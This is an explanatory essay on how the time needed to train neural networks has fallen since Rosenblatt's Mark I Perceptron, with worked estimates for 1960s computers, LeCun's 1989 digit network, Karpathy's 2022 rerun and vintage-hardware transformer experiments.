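# How the time needed to train neural networks has fallen since the 1960s, and whether the fall carries over to today's largest training runs

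## The claim that a year of training became a second

An artificial neural network is a program, or occasionally a purpose-built machine, that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote for it. The learning phase, called training, can last less than a second or several months, depending on the network and the computer. Training time has mattered since the late 1950s, when the first networks learned to tell letters apart, because a researcher who waits a week for each result can try few ideas in a year. It now also matters to people who forecast AI, because the time a large network takes to train limits how quickly its developers can release the next one.

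People sometimes claim that teaching a machine to recognise letters took about a year of computing in the 1960s and takes about a second today. No published source or measurement supporting this has come to light, so it remains a hypothesis to test.

The closest published match to this claim is a recollection by Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reprints part of a 2021 interview in which he explains how he gave up on neural networks as a graduate student at Berkeley. After Geoffrey Hinton visited, in 1981 as Norvig remembers it, the students wrote a network from scratch. It learned exclusive-or (answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes) and then something a little harder. They ran it overnight on their first real problem, but it did not settle on a solution. After another day it still had not, and they went back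 to other methods. Norvig said that with today's computing power, "it probably would have converged after five seconds".

If overnight plus a day comes to 36 hours, the speed-up in that story is about 26,000-fold, whereas going from a year to a second would be a speed-up of roughly 30 million. The decade is wrong too, Norvig does not name the task, and the five seconds are a guess. The original run never finished, so the true ratio could be far larger. But the home-made program may have failed to converge because of a bug, in which case more speed would not have helped and there is no ratio to calculate. A story like this could have acquired rounder numbers as people retold it, though nothing shows that it did.

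There is also some reason to doubt that anyone trained a network for a year. In a 1981 profile that Liu also excerpts, Marvin Minsky recalled abandoning large random networks because they might need thousands or millions of neurons and he could not afford such a machine. Looking back in 1990 over thirty years of work, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that limited computer speed kept simulated networks small. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a 2026 essay from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quotes them. Faced with a slow computer, these researchers shrank the network or dropped the project. The "year" therefore looks more like an estimate of how long training would have taken than a time that a laboratory recorded.

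### A small network and how it learns

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his colleagues built the Mark I Perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. According to Nagy (2011), in *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor*, it had 400 sensory units, which registered an image, 8 response units, which gave the answer, and 512 association units between them. Nagy, who took his doctorate under Rosenblatt, adds that commercial machines had already been reading letters for several years. The Mark I was new because it learned to read them by being corrected when it made a mistake.

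In a simplified network of the same shape, each unit adds up the signals that reach it and switches on if the total is high enough. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one affects the other. The wiring from the image to the middle units is fixed, as in Rosenblatt's simplest designs, but each of the 512 middle units has an adjustable connection to each of the 8 response units. The network therefore stores everything it learns about letters in 512 × 8 = 4,096 weights.

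A training example is a picture of a letter together with the right answer. For each picture, the program compares the network's output with the answer and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, similarly defines training as an automated process of successive changes to the weights that narrows the gap between desired and actual output. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch. One epoch is rarely enough, because each correction is small and may partly undo an earlier one. A training run is the whole continuous process from the starting weights to the final ones, and training time is how long the run takes by the clock.

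Many programs process several examples together before each change to the weights. The number of examples processed together is the batch size. Whatever the batch size, each change starts from the weights the last change produced, so the changes must happen in sequence. These changes are the serial steps of a run, and a second computer cannot carry out step 500 while the first is still on step 499.

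The work of training can be measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Sending one picture through the adjustable part of the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or about 8,200 FLOP. In a 2018 analysis, OpenAI multiplied the operations in this forward calculation by three to include the work of finding the corrections. Doing the same here gives about 25,000 FLOP per example, which is probably somewhat high because the multiplier suits modern training methods and Rosenblatt's correction rule was simpler. With 1,000 pictures and 100 passes, numbers chosen only for illustration, the total for the run, called its training compute, is about 2.5 billion FLOP.

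### What training time consists of

Training compute measures an amount of work. Training time also depends on how fast the work goes:

**training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)**

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, written FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that peak the training run achieves. The equation holds by definition, because utilisation is whatever share makes the two sides equal. It can't predict anything without outside data, but it does show that any reported speed-up must come from a change in at least one of four quantities.

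Training the letter network above in one year would mean that the chips together averaged about 80 FLOP/s, while training it in one second would mean they averaged 2.5 billion FLOP/s.

AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in 2012, can be used to check this method. It trained on 1.2 million pictures for 90 passes. Running one picture through the network took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs. OpenAI counted two operations for each pair and tripled the result to include the corrections, which gives a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The hardware was two graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Each had a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 33%. At that rate, training would take between five and five and a half days. AlexNet's developers had reported "between five and six days".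 The close match is partly luck, since the 33% was a rule of thumb and OpenAI warned that estimates from chip time can easily be off by a factor of two. For systems from before 2012 it aimed only at the right order of magnitude, so a calculated training time for a 1960s network is at least that uncertain.

The same calculation for a large current model shows how much training time depends on the number of chips. MIT FutureTech put the training compute of a model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus at around 10^26 FLOP. It assumed the use of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. One such chip would need about 8,000 years, while 100,000 of them would finish in 29 days if they kept up that utilisation.

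The four terms change for different reasons. Training compute rises with the size of the network, the number of examples and the number of passes through them. It falls when researchers find methods that reach the same performance with less arithmetic, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. For example, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that the game-playing program AlphaZero needed an eighth of the compute to match its predecessor from a year earlier.

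Chip designers determine peak speed. The number of chips depends largely on money, and so on price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys. It also depends on dividing the work so that the chips can do it in parallel. According to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, most of the notable results of 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, because the means to train on many were uncommon. Over the next two years, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs and ran into diminishing returns from splitting the training examples among them.

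Utilisation falls whenever a chip has to wait for data from its own memory or results from another chip. OpenAI assumed only 17% utilisation for ordinary processors. Utilisation also depends on the other terms. A very small network cannot keep a large modern chip busy, so a chip with a thousand times the peak speed may shorten the run by much less than a thousand times. Adding chips can also lower utilisation, because each chip gets a smaller piece of work and spends more of its time exchanging results. Combining the best figure for each term therefore gives a training time that no one could reach in practice.

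### The rate that the claim implies

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so cutting training time from a year to a second is a speed-up of about 31.5 million times, or very nearly 25 doublings (2^25 is about 33.6 million). Spread evenly over 60 years, the speed-up would halve the time for the same job every 2.4 years. Training would get about 33% faster each year, and ten times faster every eight years.

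"About a year" and "about a second" are loose, and "the 1960s" covers a decade. It turns out not to matter very much for the rate:

| Training time then | Training time now | Doublings | Doubling time over 60 years | Speed-up per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 seconds | 28.2 | 2.1 years | 39% |
| 1 year | 1 second | 24.9 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 month | 1 second | 21.3 | 2.8 years | 28% |
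| 1 year | 1 minute | 19.0 | 3.2 years | 25% |
| 1 day | 1 second | 16.4 | 3.7 years | 21% |

An error of a factor of ten in either time shifts the doubling time by only three or four months. Replacing the year with a day makes the speed-up 365 times smaller, but lengthens the doubling time only from 2.4 years to 3.7. Norvig's guess implies one doubling every 2.7 years between 1981 and 2021, or faster if his run was far from finished.

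These rates are all plausible for computing. If training speed had kept pace with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a year of training would have shrunk to about three hundredths of a second. But plausibility is weak evidence for the claim, because the rate depends so little on the starting time that it would look just as reasonable if training had originally taken an afternoon. Finding out whether any letter-reading network of the 1960s needed a year requires records, or a calculation from the number of arithmetic operations and the speed of the machines.

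### Three questions in one

The comparison also doesn't specify what is held constant between the 1960s and now. It can be read in at least three ways, which may not give similar answers.

Running an old program unchanged on a newer machine keeps training compute constant, so any speed-up comes from the hardware and how well the program uses it. The comparison can also be made in reverse, by calculating how long older machines would have taken to perform the 10^26 FLOP that MIT FutureTech assigned to a current model. ENIAC, the American computer of 1946, ran at 500 FLOP/s and would have needed about 6 × 10^15 years. Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, would have needed around 470 years at the 25% utilisation the essay assumed for it. These calculations are only theoretical, as ENIAC could not have held the model's weights.

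Another way to compare training times is to fix the task, keeping the data and required accuracy the same, and let people use the best machine and method of the day. This is the most natural reading of "recognising letters took a year and now takes a second", and it includes algorithmic progress, since a better method may reach the old accuracy with much less arithmetic. It is also the easiest reading to get wrong, because "letter recognition" can mean telling a few printed capitals apart or the much harder job of reading the handwriting of thousands of strangers. A comparison that uses one task for the old time and the other for the new doesn't measure how much faster training has become. A current method can also be slower than the old one, because researchers often use extra computing to reduce errors, and a run that does so may take longer than the old program would on the same machine.

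Forecasters usually care about frontier runs, which are among the largest of their time. The compute used in these runs has not stayed fixed but grown enormously. OpenAI found that the training compute of well-known systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly the pace of Moore's law, and then about every 3.4 months up to 2018. If the compute used in a run grows as fast as the machines improve, training time does not fall.

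Danny Hillis, who built highly parallel computers in the 1980s, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that people dismissed such machines by citing Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that cannot be divided limits how much extra processors can speed it up. They assumed that users would run the same problem on the bigger machine. In his experience, users ran bigger problems in fields such as neural networks, where there was always more data to work on.

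## Recorded training times for letters and digits, from 1958 to today

Researchers in the 1960s rarely recorded how long a training run took. Frank Rosenblatt thought of the perceptron as a model of the brain first and a pattern recogniser second, and he measured learning as psychologists do, by counting how often the machine was exposed to each stimulus. Estimating a training time from his reports therefore requires knowing how long one exposure lasted. For the Mark I Perceptron, the people who ran the machine left a manual that makes this possible.

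### How the Mark I learned

The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a modified camera with a 20 × 20 grid of 400 light-sensitive cells in place of film. Each cell was either on or off, so a letter reached the machine as a coarse black-and-white pattern. Random wiring connected the cells to the 512 association units.

Each association unit had one adjustable weight, a voltage between −11 and +11 volts. The machine stored each weight as the position of a potentiometer, a dial like a volume control, which a small motor could turn. An association unit normally fed only one response unit, so the real machine had 512 weights, an eighth of the 4,096 in the simplified network described earlier.

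At full voltage, the motors took about 16 minutes to turn a dial once. Training didn't need complete turns, because a response unit could react to as little as 5 millivolts and a small movement was often enough to change an answer. Clearing the machine before a new experiment took longer. The operator let the motors run for about ten minutes to push every weight to a negative voltage, then for about as long again while the weights decayed towards zero, and finally for a short third stage that centred them.

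Operators taught the machine in two main ways. In forced learning, the operator set the response units to the right answer, and the motors adjusted the weights of all the association units that the picture had switched on. In error correction, the machine responded first. The operator then flipped a switch for each response unit that was wrong, and checked every few seconds whether the motors had turned far enough to correct it. Hay and colleagues wrote that error correction generally led to better learning, although it kept the operator busy.

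In long experiments, a slide projector showed the pictures. Its tray held 40 or 80 slides, and during training a timer changed the slide at any interval from 4 to 60 seconds, which is roughly how long one exposure lasted.

*Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1961) reports two experiments in which the Mark I learned letters. In the first, it learned eight large block letters that appeared in random places across much of its field of view. The learning curves run to about 30 exposures per letter for forced learning and about 40 for error correction. In the second, it learned the whole alphabet by error correction, with about 15 exposures per letter, and answered with a five-digit binary code on five of its response units.

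Fifteen exposures to each of 26 letters make 390 exposures, which would have taken 26 minutes at 4 seconds each or six and a half hours at 60 seconds each. The eight-letter experiment, with up to 320 exposures, would have taken between 21 minutes and a little over five hours. These are estimates, and the real sessions may have fallen outside these ranges because the operator made the corrections by hand. But they can't have taken anywhere near a year. Even at one exposure a minute, a year of training would include about 525,000 exposures, more than 1,300 times as many as the alphabet experiment used.

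The training was short mostly because there was so little to learn. Each letter of the alphabet appeared in one typeface and always in the same position, so the machine saw only 26 different pictures. Rosenblatt estimated that this was about the limit of its capacity. When he tried to add a second typeface, the best result was about 85%. He also noted that the machine would probably misidentify a letter that was moved from its learned position.

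In Rosenblatt's computer simulations, perceptrons learned more slowly when there were more possible pictures. Telling horizontal from vertical bars involved 40 possible pictures, and all ten networks in one comparison reached a perfect score within 300 exposures. Learning was much slower when the task was to tell squares from triangles in any position, which involved 800 possible pictures. Rosenblatt blamed this largely on the number of pictures, but also on the shapes, since a square can cover much of the same area as a triangle, while two bars at right angles overlap very little.

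### X and E after 20 examples

*The machine that learned too early* (2026), an online history of the perceptron, credits the Mark I with two results that appear to be genuine but almost certainly come from a different machine. One is 100% accuracy in telling the letters X and E apart after 20 training examples, and the other is 99.8% accuracy on squares and circles.

The recorded times go back to Rosenblatt's 1960 paper *Perceptron Simulation Experiments*. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Alex's Notes, an online collection of reading notes, the experiments simulated perceptrons on an IBM 704, a large general-purpose computer. The size of the perceptron that separated X from E also suggests that it was simulated, because it had 1,000 association units and the Mark I hardware had only 512.

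The mix-up is useful because the simulations come with a time for each picture. With 1,000 units, the computer needed 15 seconds per training picture, so ten X's and ten E's would have taken five minutes. The letters appeared in different positions and were rotated by up to 30 degrees, which made the test harder than learning a fixed alphabet, though there were only two possible answers. When Rosenblatt allowed any rotation, accuracy fell to 90% even with 60 training pictures, which would have taken 15 minutes. Telling E from F, which differ by a single stroke, was harder still. After 60 training pictures without any rotation, the network got just over 80% right.

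The longest of these runs, the one that reached 99.8%, trained a network with 500 units on 10,000 pictures of squares and circles rather than letters. At 3 seconds per picture, it took a little over eight hours.

Rosenblatt had also used the IBM 704 to demonstrate a simulated perceptron publicly for the first time, at a US Office of Naval Research press conference in July 1958. The computer received images of white cards, each with a black mark in a random position, and had to learn which side the mark was on, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. *The machine that learned too early* puts the training at 50 trials. If the simulation ran at roughly the speeds of the 1960 experiments, training took between two and a half and thirteen minutes.

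X and E were harder to tell apart on the actual Mark I. Murray's *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (1961) describes training the machine to respond to an X, then testing it on ten X's and ten examples each of nine other letters. It responded to every X and to 59% of the other examples, including all ten E's and all ten O's but only one of the ten K's.

This doesn't contradict the simulation, since the training was different. Rosenblatt's simulated network was trained on both letters, whereas Murray left training to reject wrong shapes for later experiments. In those, he used simple shapes instead of letters and also showed the machine each picture in four positions before it answered. False alarms for the X-shaped target fell to zero in a small test. But the exercise shows how much an accuracy figure from this period depends on what else the machine had to reject. Murray also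 wrote that difficult tasks normally needed several cycles of training, and that his early experiments had provided only one.

### ADALINE and MINOS II

Two other learning machines of the time belong in this history, though neither has left a training time that can go in a table.

Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff worked on ADALINE, a machine much smaller than the Mark I, at Stanford. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) deals with systems that improve their performance by changing their own structure. In ADALINE's best-known form, a person entered a pattern on a 4 × 4 grid of switches, read the error from a meter and turned knobs to reduce it. The grid was just large enough for a crude T or J. Training time depended mainly on how quickly someone could flip the switches and turn the knobs, so even a precise record of it would be a poor measure of computing speed.

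MINOS II, built by the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1962, stored its weights in magnetic cores, small rings that electric current can magnetise, instead of motor-driven dials. Circuits based on such cores could switch up to about 10,000 times a second, whereas a single correction on the Mark I could take many seconds. The cores therefore removed the slowest mechanical part of learning. A machine like MINOS II would probably have spent most of its training time waiting for the next character.

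No known source gives a clock time for either machine. Based on size alone, ADALINE's tasks would have taken minutes, but there is too little information to estimate a time for MINOS II.

### Three days in 1989 and 90 seconds in 2022

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, published by Yann LeCun and colleagues in 1989, describes the best-documented case, a network that learned to read handwritten digits. Training it took three days, far longer than any of the runs described so far. It ran on a SUN-4/260, a workstation of the kind engineers then had in their offices.

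Unlike the Mark I, this network could adjust the weights in every layer. LeCun's team used backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the network's answer to calculate how much each weight contributed to that error. In 1961, Rosenblatt had experimented with a more primitive version that chose which units to correct partly at random. It helped small simulated networks tell horizontal from vertical bars, but the networks became unstable if the weights in the early layers changed too often.

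The 1989 training set had 7,291 greyscale images of 16 × 16 pixels. The network had 9,760 weights but did about 64,000 multiply-and-add operations per image, because it applied the same small set of weights at many places in the image. Training went through the full set 23 times, for a total of 167,693 image presentations, and changed the weights after each one. The trained network misclassified 5.0% of the 2,007 test images, which were not used in training.

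The workstation spent an average of about 1.5 seconds on each presentation, whereas the IBM 704 in 1960 had needed 3 to 15 seconds per picture with a far smaller network. The computer was much faster, but the run took days instead of minutes because the researchers wanted the network to read many people's handwriting and trained it on thousands of examples. The longest training time in this record is therefore from 1989.

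Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, repeated the run in 2022 and wrote about it in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. Students can now repeat the steps on a shared research computer using Chameleon's course material, *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now"*.

Karpathy rebuilt the network with current software and trained it in about 90 seconds on the main processor of a MacBook Air laptop. His version misread 82 test images (4.1%), slightly better than the original, but it misread 45 training images, compared with the original's 10.

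Three days is 259,200 seconds, so the speed-up is about 2,900-fold. Over 33 years, training speed doubled every 2.9 years on average, which is an increase of about 27% a year. At that rate, a run that took a year would take about 16 seconds sixty years later.

The two runs match well but not perfectly. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy took digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, and shrank them to the old size. These may be a little easier or harder than the originals. The 1989 paper didn't fully explain how the team had wired two of the layers or set the starting weights, so he had to guess. He also used a simpler rule for changing the weights, which LeCun's team had said would make little difference to the speed of learning. None of this could plausibly account for much of a 2,900-fold difference, but it means the small gap in test errors shouldn't be taken seriously.

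The calculation from the first section gives about 380,000 FLOP per presentation and 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP for the run. The workstation must therefore have averaged about 250,000 FLOP/s and the laptop about 700 million FLOP/s, which is a small fraction of the laptop's peak speed.

Karpathy also tried an A100, a GPU that Nvidia sells for large AI computations, and it was slower than the laptop. He thought the likely reason was the network's small size, together with training on one image at a time. He estimated that processing all the training images together on the A100 could make the run about another hundred times faster, cutting it to roughly a second. But the weights would then change only once per pass, so 23 passes would produce 23 changes instead of 167,693, and the network might not learn to read the digits as well.

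### What modern methods added

After matching the old result, Karpathy asked how much better the network could have been in 1989 if its designers had known what he knew. He changed the training methods one after another, keeping the network's size and the number of training images roughly the same. Before these changes, the network misread 82 test images.

Karpathy first changed the way the program measured errors, so that it treated the ten digits as competing answers. The network then classified every training image correctly but misread 87 test images, slightly more than before. Switching to AdamW, a newer method for adjusting the weights, reduced the test errors to 72. The network was now memorising its training images instead of learning general features, so he made memorising harder by shifting the images at random by up to one pixel. With this change and 60 passes through the training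 images instead of 23, the errors fell to 43. Finally, he switched off some of the network's units at random during training, also to discourage memorising, and used a simpler rule for when a unit responds. After 80 passes, the network misread 32 test images, or 1.6%.

These changes cut the errors by about 60% but lengthened training. Eighty passes take about three and a half times as long as 23, so Karpathy estimated that the improved version would have needed almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation, which corresponds to about five minutes on the laptop. The final error rate may be slightly too low, because he could see the results on the test images while deciding what to change next.

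More data helped too. With 50,000 training images and 100 passes, the old methods left 54 errors, and adding the modern methods reduced them to 24. The added accuracy again required more training time. At the laptop's earlier speed, these five million presentations would take about 45 minutes.

### Digits and letters today

A computer can now learn to read characters in about a second, depending on the characters and on how many mistakes are acceptable. Rosenblatt's fixed alphabet would take less than a second. Karpathy's laptop trained a much larger network at about half a millisecond per image, and at that speed the alphabet's 390 exposures would take a fifth of a second. The twenty X's and E's would take about a hundredth of a second.

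The usual test for digits today is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 × 28 pixels. A plain network with 100 units between the image and the ten possible answers has 79,400 weights. One pass through the training images takes about 2.9 × 10^10 FLOP, by the same rule as before. The laptop in Karpathy's experiment, working on one image at a time, would take about 40 seconds to complete that pass.

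Training is much faster when the computer processes a few hundred images at once. If the gain is the hundredfold that Karpathy expected from a GPU, one pass takes 0.4 seconds and two take less than a second. A recent laptop can reach a similar speed when it processes images in large batches. Networks of this kind typically get about 95% of the test digits right after two or three passes, which is about what LeCun's network achieved in 1989 on different images.

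Reaching 97 or 98% usually takes about ten passes, or roughly four seconds at the same speed. A data-centre GPU could probably still do it within a second. In batches of 500 images, ten passes involve 1,200 weight updates, which leaves 0.8 milliseconds for each, and updating a network this small takes less than that. These figures are calculated and cover only the training itself. Starting the program and loading the images can easily take longer. Accuracy above 99% generally requires a network more like LeCun's, which does more arithmetic per image and more often takes minutes to train on an ordinary laptop.

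Letters are harder than digits. EMNIST, a collection in the same format as MNIST, includes a set of about 125,000 training images of handwritten letters. Capitals and small letters share the same 26 labels, so the network has to learn to group "G" with "g" but to tell a small "l" from a capital "I". One pass takes about twice as long as with MNIST, or 0.8 seconds at the speed assumed above, and a small network usually gets between 85 and 90% of the letters right after several passes. "About a second" is a fair description of the time needed to reach 95% on digits, but it is somewhat optimistic for handwritten letters on ordinary hardware, for which "a few seconds" is safer.

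The table lists the main cases. Times marked "calculated" come from the number of presentations and the time each one took, or from the amount of arithmetic.

| Year | Task | Adjustable weights | Training examples | Machine | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | X or E, moved and slightly rotated | 1,000 | 20 | IBM 704 | 5 minutes (calculated) | 100% |
| 1960 | E or F, moved | 1,000 | 60 | IBM 704 | 15 minutes (calculated) | just over 80% |
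| 1960 | Square or circle | 500 | 10,000 | IBM 704 | 8 hours (calculated) | 99.8% |
| 1961 | 26 letters, one typeface, fixed position | 512 | 26, shown about 15 times each | Mark I | 26 minutes to 6.5 hours (calculated) | near the machine's limit |
| 1989 | Handwritten digits | 9,760 | 7,291, shown 23 times each | SUN-4/260 | 3 days | 95.0% |
| 2022 | Handwritten digits, same network | 9,760 | 7,291, shown 23 times each | MacBook Air | 90 seconds | 95.9% |
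| 2022 | The same with modern methods | 9,760 | 7,291, shown 80 times each | MacBook Air | 5 minutes (calculated) | 98.4% |
| Today | MNIST digits | 79,400 | 60,000, shown 2 or 3 times each | GPU or recent laptop | about 1 second (calculated) | about 95% |
| Today | EMNIST letters | 81,000 | about 125,000, shown 5 times each | GPU or recent laptop | about 4 seconds (calculated) | 85–90% |

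## Would a 1960s computer have needed a year?

The letter experiments of the 1960s took minutes or hours, so only a bigger job could have taken a year. The 1989 digit network is a good test case because its size and training schedule are known, and a 1960s computer could in principle have done the same arithmetic.

### Counting the operations

The training compute of the 1989 run is a product of four numbers:

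**64,000 × 2 × 3 × 167,693 ≈ 6.4 × 10^10 operations**

The network does about 64,000 multiply-and-add pairs per picture, each counted as two operations, and the training run showed it a picture 167,693 times. The factor of 3 accounts for learning, because after the network processes a picture, backpropagation does two more calculations of about the same size. One passes the error back from each layer to the layer before it, and the other works out how much each weight contributed to the error.

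The factor of 3 is about 10% too high for this network, because the program does not need to pass the error back to the pixels. But the product leaves out the work of updating the 9,760 weights, which adds about 5%, and of computing the function that each unit applies to its total. These errors roughly cancel.

A computer would have to average about 2,000 operations per second to finish in a year, or a little over 100,000 to finish in a week.

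### Training times on real machines

The IBM 1130, a small computer introduced in 1965, would have needed just over a year. It had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, so it built each floating-point operation out of many simpler ones. In its user's guide, IBM (1970) gave typical times of 460 microseconds (millionths of a second) for an addition and 560 for a multiplication. At the resulting average of 1,960 operations per second, the run would have taken 380 days. Processing a single picture would have taken more than three minutes.

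Those 380 days cover only the arithmetic. In Fortran, the usual language for numerical work, finding a number in a list took the 1130 another 280 microseconds. Each multiply-and-add needs two of these look-ups, plus 360 microseconds to store the result and 50 to go round the loop. This nearly doubles the time for each multiply-and-add, from 1,020 microseconds to 1,990, so the run would have taken about two years. IBM also sold a faster 1130 that needed 60% of the time, and on it the Fortran version would have taken about 15 months.

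A skilled programmer could have done much better by using only whole numbers, which the 1130 handled far more quickly, adding them in 12 microseconds and multiplying them in 30. The arithmetic alone would then have taken only 16 days. A Fortran program would still have needed about eight months because of the look-ups, so the programmer would have had to use assembly language, which means writing out each machine instruction. The program would also have needed extra steps to keep the numbers within range. A total of a month or two seems possible, but that is a guess.

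The large scientific computers of the time were much faster. IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959) gives 14.6 microseconds for a floating-point addition and 26.5 for a multiplication. At about 49,000 operations per second, the arithmetic alone would have taken 15 days. Loading, storing and looping would probably have stretched the run to about three weeks. Invention & Technology's *A Few Words About This Picture* puts the 7090 at 50,000 to 100,000 operations per second, so the 15-day estimate is based on a speed at the slow end of that range. Even the 709, the vacuum-tube machine that the 7090 replaced, would have needed only about three months for the arithmetic.

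The CDC 6600, which Control Data Corporation introduced in 1964, could work on several operations at once. It had one unit for floating-point addition, which took 400 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and two for multiplication, which took 1,000, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Functional units in the CDC 6600*. With all three units busy, it could do 4.5 million operations per second, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Performance*. At that rate, the digit run would have taken four hours. But the rate assumes that the numbers are already in the processor's registers, its small set of working slots, and fetching them from memory causes delays.

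A measured speed is a better guide. Dongarra's *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* compares how fast about 100 computers solved a system of 100 linear equations, which also consists mostly of multiplying and adding. The 6600 reached 480,000 operations per second, or 11% of its peak. At that speed, the digit run would have taken 37 hours. With another of the company's Fortran compilers, which translate Fortran into machine instructions, the 6600 reached 360,000 operations per second, and the run would have taken about 50 hours.

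The estimate of 37 hours for the 6600, a computer from 1964, is shorter than the three days that LeCun's team needed in 1989 because it is for a program as efficient as the equation solver. LeCun's team used a general-purpose simulator for neural networks, and a similar simulator on the 6600 might have needed several days too.

| Computer | Year | Operations per second | Source of the speed | Time for the 1989 digit run |
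|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 709 | 1958 | 7,900 | IBM's instruction times | 3 months |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 49,000 | IBM's instruction times | 15 days |
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 480,000 | measured on linear equations | 37 hours |
| IBM 1130 | 1965 | 2,000 | IBM's typical times | 1 year |
| DEC KA-10 | 1967 | 40,000 | measured on linear equations | 19 days |
| CDC 7600 | 1969 | 3.3 million | measured on linear equations | 5 hours |

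So "about a year" is right for a small computer of the mid-1960s, given a task and a method from 1989, but it is about 25 times too long for a 7090 and more than 200 times too long for a 6600.

The result could also have taken a year because few researchers had a 7090 to themselves. Training needed about 367 hours of computing (15 days), so someone who could use the machine for one hour every night would have waited a year.

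### Memory and the cost of machine time

Memory would have been tight on the 1130. Each weight would have taken two of its 16-bit words, so the 9,760 weights would have filled 19,520 of the 32,768 words in the largest version of the machine. Everything else, including the program, would have had to fit in the remaining 13,000 or so. The 7090 had the same number of words, but each was 36 bits and could hold a whole weight, so it would have had plenty of room.

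The pictures have about 1.9 million pixels in total, too many for either memory, so the 7090 would have had to read them from magnetic tape. That would hardly have slowed it down. With one six-bit character per pixel, enough for 64 shades of grey, each picture takes 256 characters. IBM gave the capacity of a reel as about 22,000 records of 300 characters, so all 7,291 pictures would have filled about a third of one. IBM's faster tape unit would have read them all once in less than two minutes, compared with 16 hours of arithmetic for each pass.

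Machine time was expensive. The Computer History Museum's *IBM 7094 Computer* gives a price of $3 million to $3.5 million for the 7094, a somewhat faster successor to the 7090. Spread over five years of non-stop use, that price works out to $25,000 to $30,000 for 367 hours. At only one eight-hour shift each weekday, the same hours would cost more than $100,000. Neither figure includes staff, electricity or repairs.

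The smallest 1130 rented for roughly $700 a month, so a year's rental would have cost at least $8,000, and considerably more for a model with enough memory. The slow computer may have been the cheaper way to do the job.

These are also the times for a run that works on the first attempt. Researchers usually need several attempts to find suitable settings, and twenty attempts at 15 days each would have occupied a 7090 for ten months.

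### Modern methods on old computers

In *ATTN/11*, the programmer dbrll describes two projects that bring modern training methods to old computer designs. One is Xortran, a small network that learns exclusive-or, the task Norvig's group of students started with. It learns by backpropagation, and dbrll wrote it in Fortran IV, a 1960s version of the language, for the IBM 1130 and the PDP-11/20, a small computer that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) introduced in 1970. Backpropagation therefore didn't require a newer programming language. But exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so Xortran tests whether the method fits on such a machine, not whether it could do useful work there.

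The other project, ATTN/11, trains a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers use a calculation called attention to determine which parts of the input matter for each part of the output. This one has a single layer and 1,216 weights, and it learns to reverse a sequence of eight digits. That would be trivial for an ordinary program, but the network has to learn that the first digit belongs in last place, whatever the digit is.

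The first version was in Fortran and used floating-point numbers. It needed 1,500 steps, and every 100 steps took 25 minutes. Then dbrll changed the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights. The whole network had used one rate, and dbrll made it eight times higher for the attention weights and four times lower for the output weights. This cut the number of steps to 600.

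The final version is in assembly language and uses fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as whole numbers with a fixed scale. The network reads its input in units of 1/256 and calculates the corrections in units of 1/32,768. It looks up exponentials in a 256-entry table instead of calculating them. It learned the task perfectly in 350 steps.

| Version | Steps | Computer | Time | Status |
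|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortran, one learning rate | 1,500 | IBM 1130 | possibly a week | estimated |
| Fortran, one learning rate | 1,500 | PDP-11 | 6.5 hours | estimated |
| Fortran, three learning rates | 600 | PDP-11 | 2.5 hours | estimated |
| Assembly language, fixed-point | 350 | PDP-11/34A | 5.5 minutes | measured |
| Assembly language, fixed-point | 350 | PDP-11/44 | about 3.5 minutes | measured |

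The 5.5-minute figure comes from dbrll's own PDP-11/34A. A demonstration on another real machine, a PDP-11/44 from 1979, took about 3.5 minutes, according to daily.dev's *Training a neural network on a vintage PDP-11 from 1979*. The program also runs on emulators, which imitate the old computer on a new one, but dbrll warns that the timing of SIMH, a common emulator, isn't exact.

Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* reported in 2026 that a 1960s IBM had also trained the transformer. But dbrll only estimates that training on that machine would have taken a week, and even that looks too long. If the program learns from one sequence at a time, each step takes about 57,000 operations. By IBM's timings, an 1130 would have needed about a minute per step in Fortran, so 1,500 steps would have taken about a day. Training could have taken longer if the program didn't fit in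 memory and the computer had to keep fetching parts of it from disk.

Going from 6.5 hours to 5.5 minutes is a speed-up of about 70 times on the same type of computer. Cutting the number of steps from 1,500 to 350 made training about four times faster, and cutting the time per step from 15 seconds to just under one made it about 16 times faster again. The fixed-point arithmetic must have helped a great deal, but dbrll switched from Fortran to assembly language at the same time, so we can't separate the two effects.

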